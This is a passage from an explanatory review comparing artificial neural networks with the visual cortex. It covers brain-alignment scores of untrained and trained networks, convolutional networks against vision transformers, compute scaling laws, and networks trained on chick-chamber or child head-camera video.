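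The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require fitting a regression. The method measures how much the network's responses differ between each pair of pictures, does the same for activity in a person's V1, and correlates the two lists of differences by rank. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the network also tend to produce similar activity in V1.

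The correlation with V1 was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. Both are tiny, but the scans were noisy, and one person's list correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.051. The untrained network therefore did about as well as another person's brain. Reaching this level does not require a network. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, used only each picture's average brightness and obtained 0.054.

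The same paper showed that the untrained network's lead depended on image size. The trained network had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the test used images 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger tested both networks at 32 pixels, the difference nearly vanished (−0.001). The difference grew steadily with image size, mostly because the trained network got worse.

Leutenegger (2026) had to withdraw the main result of another paper in the series, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*. The paper tracked how well networks matched V1 during training, and reported that two learning rules modelled on the brain preserved the match better than backpropagation. A correction three months later attributed this result to a software bug that had left part of the networks in training mode during the test. With the bug fixed, one of the two rules reduced the match more than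 backpropagation did.

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger found a more basic problem. Every picture evokes a shared activity pattern as well as one of its own. If the analyst doesn't subtract the shared pattern, V1's responses to two pictures that both drive it strongly will look alike, whatever the pictures show. The comparison then mainly reflects how strongly each picture drives V1, which depends largely on the picture's contrast. The untrained network's responses to different pictures also differ mostly in strength, so it gets a higher score.

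Subtracting the common pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network would also lead in scans of eight other people if the common pattern stayed in the data. It did in all eight, by 0.116. With the usual correction for that dataset, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network. In the original data, 5 of the 28 favoured it, 9 favoured the trained network and 14 showed no clear difference.

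In a fitted regression planned before the analysis, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets. Its lead in the original scans was between 0.021 and 0.045, depending on how much spatial detail the regression could use. So the best current evidence is that training slightly improves this network's match to V1. However, a simple set of brightness and contrast measurements predicted V1 better than either network at every level of spatial detail. At the finest level, where the trained network did best, it scored 0.088 and the measurements scored 0.111. V1 scores this low can't reliably show how much a network has learned or still has to learn.

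These corrections don't overturn the Johns Hopkins result, because Leutenegger re-examined the small CIFAR-10 networks and six standard ImageNet models, while Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested very wide networks and also looked beyond V1. But the ranking can easily flip. For four of the six ImageNet models, two defensible analyses of the same V1 data gave clear but opposite results.

### Does a brain-like start make a task cheaper to learn?

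A network can resemble the visual cortex and still be poor at recognising objects. The untrained CORnet-S that had 54 per cent of the trained network's brain match reached only 5 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy, even after Geiger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its output. Critical training kept three-quarters of the match to the visual areas but only about 40 per cent of the accuracy. In the comparison where the untrained network had the higher V1 score, Leutenegger measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten categories, and the trained network's at 75 per cent.

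An untrained network that can't yet recognise anything might still learn to do so quickly. Testing this requires training the network and counting the examples it needs. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* offers a hint, reporting that designs selected for their match to late visual areas became competitive after ordinary supervised training. But that result doesn't show that they needed less training.

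Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*. They built an 11-layer network whose supposedly innate part is fixed from the start. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters: eight wavelets, which respond to edges at different angles much as V1 cells do, and one blurring filter. The layer then mixes the filter outputs, and training changes only the mixing weights. Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) had argued in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* that models of the visual cortex don't need to learn their spatial filters.

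A program can set the mixing weights without labels or backpropagation. Starting at the first layer, it passes natural images through the filters and uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of outputs that vary most from image to image. Those combinations become the layer's weights, and the program moves on to the next layer.

This stage produced features that people could recognise. Passi and colleagues showed volunteers a group of 24 images that all activated one of the network's final features strongly, or all activated it weakly, and asked which of two other groups it resembled. Volunteers were right 68 per cent of the time for the untrained network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 87 per cent after the network had processed 10,000 unlabelled images. For a network trained on a million labelled images, they were right 96 per cent of the time. The fixed filters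 and layout thus gave the network some recognisable structure before training, and the 10,000 images added about as much again.

The researchers then trained the network further with labels and compared it with an identical one that had skipped the unlabelled stage. When both had only 1,000 labelled images, one from each ImageNet category, the network with the unlabelled stage predicted activity in higher visual cortex substantially better. With 10,000 images, the two predicted it about equally well.

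The unlabelled stage did reduce the number of examples needed to recognise objects. On miniImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, the network that had gone through this stage reached a given accuracy with fewer training samples, even counting the 10,000 unlabelled images. The advantage also appeared when the researchers limited training to between 10 and 100 categories with 10 to 100 images each, and it shrank as the number of categories grew. Freezing the network's first five layers after the unlabelled stage reduced accuracy only a little. Freezing the same layers at random mixing weights reduced it much more, although those layers contained the same wavelets.

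Both networks had the same architecture, so the wavelets can't explain the difference between them. Passi and colleagues also found that, without the unlabelled stage, their wavelet network learned at about the same pace as ResNet-50, which has to learn its spatial filters. On this evidence, building V1-like filters into a network did not by itself noticeably reduce the training needed for object recognition. Early experience of natural images did help. It requires no labels, but it still counts as training when training is measured in images.

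As a control, Passi and colleagues shuffled the mixing weights within their network after the unlabelled stage, which kept the weights' overall distribution but destroyed the features they formed. The network then learned about as slowly as one that had started from ordinary random weights. In *Wiring Up Vision*, Geiger and colleagues also sampled weights at random, but they preserved more structure by sampling whole filters from clusters. They acknowledge that their method ignores how the filters in one layer depend on those in another. This may be why their network matched the early visual areas before training but still had to learn almost all of its object recognition.

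## Does the advantage last as training grows?

Built-in structure helps most when training is short. To test whether the advantage lasts, researchers have to compare structured and general networks as they train them on more data. Computer vision has several such comparisons because convolutional networks and vision transformers are used for the same tasks.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

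Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took a transformer designed for text, changed it as little as possible, and fed it patches of an image as if they were words. Each patch carries learned numbers that mark its position, but at the start of training these numbers contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

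The researchers trained the transformers on three collections of labelled images: ImageNet (1.3 million images), its larger version ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's private JFT-300M (303 million). After training on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. After training on the larger collections, the transformers scored above the ResNets.

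The collections differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained both designs on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took slightly more compute to run when both were trained on 9 million images, but the transformer did better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

Convolution made up for a shortage of images, but it did not save compute when images were plentiful. With all 303 million images available, the transformers needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five test datasets. Hybrids, which put convolutional layers in front of a transformer, slightly outperformed pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this lead disappeared in larger models.

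The trained transformers had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position numbers, and parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches. This local attention was weaker in the hybrids, whose convolutional layers already served a similar function. A general network can evidently learn locality, but it needs training images to do so.

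ResNets were several years old by then, and part of their disadvantage came from how people trained them. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with a recipe similar to those used for vision transformers. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent with no change to the architecture, although the new recipe used 300 passes through the data instead of 90. They then borrowed design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer non-linear steps, but left out attention. Accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent, slightly above that of a transformer with similar compute per image. About half of the total gain came from the recipe. The finished design, ConvNeXt, is still purely convolutional.

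In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs using much more training compute. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and compared the results with published scores for transformers. They measured compute in core-hours, where one core-hour is one hour on one core of a Google TPU chip.

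| Network | Design | Core-hours of pre-training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformer figures are estimates, and those networks trained on a slightly smaller set of 3 billion images. Core-hours also depend on the hardware, and the NFNets had been optimised for this chip. Even so, the differences in accuracy are tiny. In the invented example earlier, the structured network had a higher error floor and eventually did worse. These results give no sign that convolution raises the error floor for ordinary photographs, even after billions of images.

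Combining the designs can still greatly reduce the number of distinct images needed, though it reduces training steps far less. In *CoAtNet* (2021), the best hybrid pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 88.56 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.55 per cent for the largest transformer from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The transformer was 2.3 times larger and had learned from 23 times as many images, but it had trained for only 2.2 times as many steps. Convolution can't be credited with the whole 23-fold reduction in images, because the transformer's images had noisier labels and the hybrid used a newer training recipe.

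Bad structure can also matter less in larger models. A standard transformer alternates between layers that exchange information among patches and layers that process each patch separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged the two kinds of layer into one, which put fewer constraints on how the network could use its weights. The merged network did clearly better among small models with similar numbers of parameters, but the difference was marginal among large models.

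### Which networks become brain-like with the least data?

ImageNet accuracy measures task performance, not how brain-like or human-like a network is. In their scaling study, Gokce and Schrimpf tracked neural and behavioural alignment as training grew. They tested more than 600 networks, including ResNets and EfficientNets (both convolutional), ConvNeXts, vision transformers and the recurrent CORnet-S. To separate the effect of size from that of design, they also built 33 versions of one small ResNet with different widths and depths.

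They trained the networks from scratch on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. To vary the amount of data, they kept only 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category, which for ImageNet meant between 1,000 and 300,000 images in total. They scored each network on the V1, V2, V4, IT and behavioural benchmarks.

ResNets and EfficientNets predicted the neural recordings fairly well before any training. ConvNeXts and vision transformers started lower and needed considerable training before their scores began to rise. When images were scarce, CORnet-S scored higher than both the convolutional networks and the transformers. Its lead shrank as the datasets grew, and with enough training all the model families reached similar scores.

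Behavioural alignment began near zero in every family. Before training, the built-in structure helped some networks predict neural activity, but it did not help any of them reproduce the mistakes that primates make. *Wiring Up Vision* also found a low behavioural score before training.

The slow start of the ConvNeXts and transformers required a change to the usual scaling law. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted

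L = E + A/(C + 10^λ)^a,

where L is the mismatch with the brain or behaviour. The extra term, 10^λ, keeps the curve almost flat until the training budget C reaches about that size. At much larger budgets the term hardly matters. This describes a disadvantage that fades with training, which fits the data better than a permanent penalty would.

More data improved alignment more than larger networks did. As compute (C) increased, alignment improved most when the number of training samples grew in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3. That means about five times as many samples and twice as many parameters for ten times the compute.

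A small vision transformer took many more steps to reach a given alignment when it learned from labels than when it learned by self-supervision, while a ResNet-50 progressed at a similar pace either way. Some of the advantage of convolutional networks may therefore come from learning better from labels, which carry little information and which animals rarely receive.

### How much compute would human-like behaviour take?

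Across the families, Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the effect of compute with two curves:

- neural alignment: S = 0.48 − 0.55/C^0.16
- behavioural alignment: S = 1 − 1.4/C^0.06

S is the alignment score, where 1 is the best possible, and C is training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOPs. The fit excludes ConvNeXt and transformer runs with fewer than 300 images per category, so it describes those designs only after their slow start. The formulas give the following scores for some compute budgets.

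| Training compute (FLOPs) | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Neural alignment rises quickly, then levels off near 0.48. Behavioural alignment starts lower but overtakes it, and its fitted curve has no ceiling below a perfect score. Taken at face value, this supports the view that a general network will behave like a person if it trains for long enough.

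The exponent of 0.06 makes the wait extremely long. The remaining behavioural mismatch is 1.4/C^0.06. If compute grows by a factor k, the mismatch shrinks by a factor k^0.06, so halving it requires

k^0.06 = 2, or k = 2^(1/0.06) ≈ 2^16.7 ≈ 100,000.

A network with a behavioural score of 0.47 after 10²⁰ FLOPs would need about 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach 0.73. To reach 0.9 it would need about 10³² FLOPs, which would take four billion years on a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.

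These figures come from extrapolating a curve far beyond the networks it was fitted to, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Small errors in the exponent also change the factor greatly. An exponent that rounds to 0.06 could be as low as 0.055, which would put the factor at about 300,000, or as high as 0.065, which would put it at about 43,000. The perfect score at the end is just as uncertain, because a slightly steeper curve with a ceiling below 1 could look much the same over a limited range.

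The curve also describes networks trained to classify images from ImageNet and EcoSet. Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 existing models, some of them trained on larger and more varied datasets. Extensive pre-training improved behavioural alignment but did not raise the plateau in neural alignment. Better data might therefore be a more efficient way to produce human-like behaviour than using more compute on the same images.

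Because the curve is shallow, a large saving in compute can correspond to a small difference in behaviour. Suppose a brain-derived prior let a network reach the same behavioural score with a tenth of the compute. At equal compute, that network would have only about 13 per cent less mismatch than one without the prior, because 10^0.06 is about 1.15. A prior that halved the mismatch at equal compute would have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

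### Architecture or training recipe?

Gokce and Schrimpf trained some families of networks differently from others. For ConvNeXts and vision transformers, they used the developers' recipes. They trained most of the others for 100 passes through the data, with a simpler method and only mild changes to the images, such as random cropping and mirroring. The ConvNeXt recipe from Liu and colleagues blends pairs of images and erases random patches, which helps prevent overfitting over 300 passes through the full ImageNet. It may work badly with one or ten images per category, so some of the slow start could come from the recipe.

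ConvNeXt has local connections and shared weights, the two properties that reduced the number of examples needed in the mathematical models. Yet its results resembled those of the vision transformers, and Gokce and Schrimpf put both in their group with weak inductive biases. This suggests that convolution alone is not enough to give a network an early advantage.

The recipe can't explain the whole difference, because ConvNeXts and transformers already predicted neural activity less well before training began. Their design or initial weights must account for that initial gap. Unlike a ResNet, ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate patches in its first layer, and it also uses larger filters and fewer non-linear steps. Any of these differences could matter. The design, the recipe or both could affect how quickly the networks improve during training. Training every family with both recipes would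 separate the two effects, much as Liu and colleagues did when they trained an old ResNet with a new recipe.

This objection applies less when CORnet-S is compared with ResNets and EfficientNets, because all three used the same simple training recipe. Its early lead over them is therefore better evidence for brain-like design than its lead over transformers. But CORnet-S differs from a ResNet in more than its recurrence, so the lead can't be credited to recurrence alone.

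### Do other brain recordings show the same convergence?

The five benchmarks use a limited set of monkey recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the neural tests to eight datasets, which include electrode recordings from macaques and functional MRI, EEG and MEG data from humans. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, while EEG and MEG pick up electrical and magnetic signals, respectively, outside the head.

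The pattern was much the same. With very little training, CORnet-S had high average alignment and the vision transformers had lower alignment. The gaps shrank as training grew, and the transformers could pass CORnet-S at larger scales. Alignment levelled off with every recording method, which is good evidence that the convergence isn't peculiar to one set of monkey recordings. However, most of the networks came from the earlier study, so the differences in training recipe carried over. The images were also static, and recurrence may be more useful for video.

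The follow-up gives reason to doubt that the plateau near 0.48 is a fixed limit of the networks, because the score also depends on how alignment is measured. Alignment kept improving when the researchers fitted the regression to more pairs of images and brain responses. On one large macaque dataset, replacing the regression with a more flexible method that shared information between subjects raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 without changing the networks.

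Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings, alternating with ordinary image classification. A small vision transformer usually gained more from this than a ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt, which gained little and sometimes got worse. The researchers suggest that the transformer's more flexible features adapt more easily. But even the transformer's average alignment rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent.

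### What does a general network need to become brain-like?

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without labels. They trained each version from scratch, keeping the general design the same while varying the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image. They then used each network's activity to predict functional MRI scans from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

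For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual MRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. These correlations are averaged over a large part of the brain, including many regions that respond weakly to pictures. At the best location, the correlation reached 0.45.

The network reached half of its final score within the first 2 per cent of training, or about 800 million images. That is about 80 times the roughly 10 million images that a young macaque sees at one per second. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two milestones are not equivalent, but it suggests that a general network can become brain-like after training on far more images than any infant could see.

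Model size had a consistent but small effect. Increasing the parameters from 21 million to 1.1 billion, about 50 times as many, raised the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of the improvement was in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, rather than in V1 or V2.

To test whether the type of image matters, the researchers trained three copies of one model on 10 million images each. One copy was trained on the ordinary photographs used for DINOv3, another on satellite images and the third on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the model trained on ordinary photographs scored highest in every brain region studied. Some brain-like features seem to develop from almost any natural image, while others depend on the kind of scene people see.

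The networks also acquired these features in a recognisable order, matching early visual areas first and prefrontal areas last. Regions that the networks matched later tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. The order of learning can therefore resemble human development even when the amount of experience differs. The brain data came only from adults, so they can't show whether infants' brains pass through the same stages as the networks.

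Raugel and colleagues varied the size of a transformer but kept its basic architecture. To test other architectures, they compared trained and untrained versions of seven more models, including convolutional networks. How well the models matched the brain varied widely among the untrained versions and much less among the trained ones. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same convergence in a different set of models and with different brain data.

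### Why do studies disagree about architecture?

Two large comparisons of trained networks seem to contradict each other. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested 224 models against human brain responses. When they held other factors constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted these responses almost equally well. The images used in training made the largest and most consistent difference.

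Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested 32 networks for 15 known properties of human or monkey vision, rather than for how well they predicted brain activity. Architecture had the strongest influence on the results, ahead of the training images and the training method. One of the properties is Weber's law, by which people notice relative changes in size more than absolute ones. Another is the Thatcher effect, in which altered features are obvious in an upright face but hard to notice in an inverted one.

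For most properties, the researchers chose pairs of images and measured how much the network's activity differed within each pair. For example, people find an object and its left–right mirror image more alike than the object and its upside-down reflection. A network has this property if its activity also differs less for the left–right pair.

Among networks trained on ImageNet, many convolutional networks followed Weber's law, but none of the transformers did. Only the plain vision transformers came close to the human tendency to notice overall shape before local detail. ConvNeXts again resembled transformers, as they did in the scaling study, although these networks also had their own training recipes.

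The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Conwell and colleagues fitted regressions that could give more weight to a network's brain-like features and less to the rest. Two networks with quite different internal organisation can therefore score the same, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible. Rajesh and colleagues did not fit regressions this way, so anything unusual about a network's organisation still affected their result.

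Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for the similar scores. They examined hundreds of thousands of features from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. The features that best matched human brain scans were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared features had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If alignment scores depend mostly on what every trained network has in common, they will reveal little about architecture.

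How much architecture seems to matter also depends on which networks are compared. Rajesh and colleagues compared 14 architectures but only three broad types of training image (objects, scenes and faces) and a handful of training methods, so architecture had more opportunity to make a difference. Training images could still override architecture. Vision transformers did follow Weber's law when trained on scenes or faces, and the Thatcher effect appeared only in networks trained on faces.

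Architecture also had more effect on which properties a network had than on how brain-like it was overall. When Rajesh and colleagues combined the tests into one score, the top three networks were a recurrent network with a V1-like front end, an ordinary convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on scenes. CORnet-S, the early leader in both scaling studies, ranked seventeenth.

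## Can general-purpose networks learn to see from a newborn's or a child's experience?

The networks in these comparisons learned mostly from collections of photographs, which cover hundreds of categories and usually show their subject clearly. A young animal gets a continuous, shaky view of the same few places and things, with almost no labels. If a general-purpose network can learn to recognise objects from the same kind of experience, and no more of it, then brain-derived structure isn't necessary for learning to do so from little data. Researchers have tested this using the visual experience of newborn chicks, because experimenters can control everything a chick sees, and of young children, who can wear a camera.

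### One object in a white box

Controlled rearing means raising an animal in surroundings where the experimenter decides what it sees. In 2013 Justin Wood published a controlled-rearing experiment with 35 chicks. They hatched in darkness, and the experimenters used night-vision goggles to move each one into its own white chamber, which was 66 centimetres long and 42 wide and had screens for two of its walls. For the first week, one screen at a time showed a virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. The chamber contained no other objects. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay close to it, much as they would follow a hen.

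In the second week, the screens showed each chick its own object on one side and an unfamiliar one on the other, for 20 minutes every hour. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object than near the unfamiliar one. Wood had chosen two objects for which changing the viewpoint can alter the image more than swapping one object for the other, so comparing pixels would not solve the task. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges.

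Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave vision transformers nearly the same experience. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual chick around it. A camera on its head recorded ten small images a second, 64 pixels on each side, until there were 80,000 for each of the four rearing conditions in the original experiment. The training and testing went as follows:

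1. A network starts with random weights and receives the images from one rearing condition, without labels.
2. For each image, training pulls the network's representation towards those of the next two frames and pushes it away from those of other images. Frames that close together almost always show the same thing from slightly different angles.
3. The researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. The classifier learns from 11,000 labelled images, taken from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges.
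4. They test the classifier on the remaining range, and repeat the procedure until each range has been left out once.

The transformers had between 5.8 and 59.4 million parameters, and all of them did at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the others. Accuracy rose as the number of training images grew from 1,250 to 80,000. The rate of improvement was nearly the same in the larger networks as in the medium-sized ones, so the larger networks did not need more data.

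A ten-layer convolutional network trained with the same objective outperformed these transformers by 7.3 per cent. It also did 19.6 per cent better than a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of the video. The researchers suspect that the built-in spatial structure of convolution explains the difference, but they did not test this. These results suggest that the structure helps a network learn from a chick's experience but is not necessary.

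### How much does the chick's task demand?

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how well networks could recognise objects with architecture alone. They attached the same kind of linear classifier to convolutional networks with random weights and tested them, then trained the networks on the chamber images and tested them again. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

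| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the 10-layer and 34-layer networks, because both learned by comparing altered copies of single images, while the four-layer network learned by comparing neighbouring frames. The 34-layer network started 16 points ahead and finished almost nine points behind. The researchers treat each extra convolutional layer as more built-in knowledge of how images are organised, and conclude that this knowledge can take the place of learning. They also tested whether the deeper networks had run short of images, but the smaller networks still gained more with anywhere from 5,000 to 80,000 images. In the untrained transformers, extra layers made little difference.

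The table also shows how easy the test is. A 34-layer network that was never trained on images from the chamber scores 76 per cent, because the labelled classifier can find useful information even in random features. The test has only two objects, on plain white backgrounds. The classifier learns from labelled views of both, whereas a chick saw only one of them before the tests and received no labels.

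Both studies tried to make the comparison fairer. When Pandey, Wood and Wood trained the classifier on a single viewpoint range, the transformers still did about as well as the chicks. They also ran a test without labels, in which they trained a decoder to reconstruct images of only the familiar object from the frozen network's output. A trial counted as correct if the reconstruction error was smaller for the familiar object than for the unfamiliar one. The score fell to 62.1 per cent, reliably above chance but not by much. On a similar test in the 2024 study, the three smaller transformers reliably distinguished the two objects, but the largest did not. The transformers' success is therefore much less impressive when they get no more help than the chicks had.

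The claim that transformers are no more "data hungry" than chicks also depends on how one counts images. At ten images a second, the transformers' 80,000 images equal about two and a quarter hours of visual experience, while a chick that is awake half the time sees about 3 million images in its first week. But the transformers went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million showings, and the chick may have needed far less than the week of experience it was given before the test. To compare data efficiency, the experimenters would have to test chicks at different points in that week and plot their learning curve next to the network's.

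The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the view from inside the chamber contains enough information for a general learner to solve this task. In 2013 Wood had taken the chicks' success as evidence that machinery for recognising objects from any angle is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain". Wood and his co-authors on the 2024 study withdrew that inference and now argue that a general ability to learn from sequences of views would be enough. They have some evidence beyond accuracy, because most of the networks that learned from neighbouring frames did worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks did. Exact backpropagation wasn't necessary, since a convolutional network whose modules each learned from their own local error also matched the chicks.

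Chicks may still hatch with more structure than a transformer has. The researchers suggest that spontaneous activity in the retina before hatching could shape a general learner into something like a convolutional network, which raises the question of what newborns inherit. The test is also too coarse to show much about how the quality of experience affects learning. Networks trained on the same number of images from a graduate student's head-camera video generally recognised the chicks' objects about as well as networks trained in the chamber. A harder test, with many objects and cluttered scenes, might reveal much larger differences between architectures and between kinds of experience.

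### From a million years of video to a few

Recognising the things in an ordinary home is one test of whether general-purpose networks can learn to see from a child's experience. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained general-purpose self-supervised networks on head-camera video from three young children and found that the networks learned useful visual categories. The study did not establish how much video a network would need to recognise objects as well as a person.

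In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated that the algorithms would need a million years or more of such experience to recognise objects as well as people do. Orhan trained convolutional networks on 1,301 hours (54 days) of long continuous video, about half from head cameras worn by children and adults and the rest from films. Other networks were trained on a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the video. Each network was then fine-tuned with 13 labelled images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Two people who took a similar test, with the same number of labelled examples, included the right label among their five guesses about nine times in ten. The networks trained on all 54 days of video did so 43 per cent of the time.

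Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video. For one of the two learning methods Orhan tried, the figures imply a gain of about seven percentage points for every tenfold increase in video. At that rate, closing the remaining 47-point gap would take almost seven tenfold increases, or about six million times 54 days, which is roughly 900,000 years. The other method gained fewer than five points per tenfold increase, and the estimate for it was 1.4 billion years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 million to 300 billion years.

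These estimates depend heavily on how many labelled images the test allows. When Orhan doubled the number, from about 1 to 2 per cent of ImageNet, the estimates fell to 6,400 years for the first method and 2.3 million years for the other. The test with more labels is arguably fairer, because the human volunteers had surely encountered many of the categories by name before they saw the 13 examples.

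Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, came to a very different conclusion. The new study had almost four times as much video, 4,971 hours, but the more important change was to vary the size of the network and the sharpness of the images as well. Orhan trained 78 vision transformers with 22 to 633 million parameters, on amounts of video from half an hour to the full 4,971 hours. They learned by reconstructing frames with 80 per cent of the patches hidden. Orhan then fitted one formula to all the results:

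accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels per image, and the a's and b's are constants estimated from the data. Because the bracketed terms are multiplied, each extra hour of video helps more when the network is larger or the images are sharper. The next table gives the share of test images for which the right label was among the network's five guesses.

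| Network | Video | Parameters | Image size in pixels | With 1% of labels | With 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| All three doubled (projected) | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| All three quadrupled (projected) | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

With 1 per cent of the labels, doubling the amount of video, the network size and the image resolution together is expected to add 12 percentage points. In the 2021 study, doubling the video alone added about two at best. Over a gap of 40 or 50 points, that difference changes the estimate from a million years to a few. Orhan also repeated the old calculation with the new data, using only the smallest transformer and the lowest resolution, and again got between 1 and 100 million years, so the two studies agree about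 small networks. The first estimate was for a network of fixed size given more and more video, though people had some reason to read it as a conclusion about general-purpose learning.

The second estimate depends on the number of labels. The projected score passes 90 per cent with the larger set, but reaches only 83.5 per cent with the number that the human volunteers received. Recognising distorted images, such as silhouettes and noisy pictures, is harder still. People get 72.3 per cent right on a test with 16 categories. Even with 25 times as much of everything, which means 14 years of video and 15.8 billion parameters, the formula predicts 70.6 per cent with extra labels and 45.0 per cent with only the practice images that people had.

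The video is also probably more varied than what any one child sees, because about three-quarters of it comes from a collection recorded by 923 people and much of the rest is films. Its 2.3 years of uninterrupted footage equal the waking hours of about 4.6 years of life, at 12 hours a day. People do get that much visual experience, but children recognise common objects well before that age.

The larger network becomes more sample-efficient by using much more compute. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, with D counted in patches, quadrupling the parameters, the hours of video and the pixels multiplies training compute by at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, if the number of passes stays the same.

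The pessimistic study used convolutional networks and the optimistic one used transformers. At similar sizes, the two architectures gave comparable estimates. If local wiring and shared weights were the main thing missing from general-purpose networks, the study using convolutional networks should have been the optimistic one.

### What a network learned from one child

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tested what networks had learned from existing video rather than extrapolating. The strong inductive biases in the title are innate knowledge of objects, agents and space, which some developmental psychologists think infants need. Orhan and Lake trained a separate network on each of three children's recordings. The child with the most video, known as S, wore the camera for 194 hours between the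 ages of 6 and 30 months.

They scored the networks on nine tests that involved recognising objects and places or marking out objects in a picture. A score of 100 means that a network performed as well as an identical transformer trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
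| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 100 |

Training the network on one child's video thus worked as well as training it on 128,000 varied photographs. Adding video from two more children, with different homes and families, raised the score by half a point, well within the margin of error. Networks trained on 200 hours of adults' head-camera video or short YouTube clips got similar scores, so the child's point of view gave no clear advantage on these tests.

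Architecture didn't matter much here either. A convolutional network and the transformers did about equally well, except for the smallest transformer, which did worse. All of these networks still have some built-in structure, as Orhan and Lake point out, though the transformers have less.

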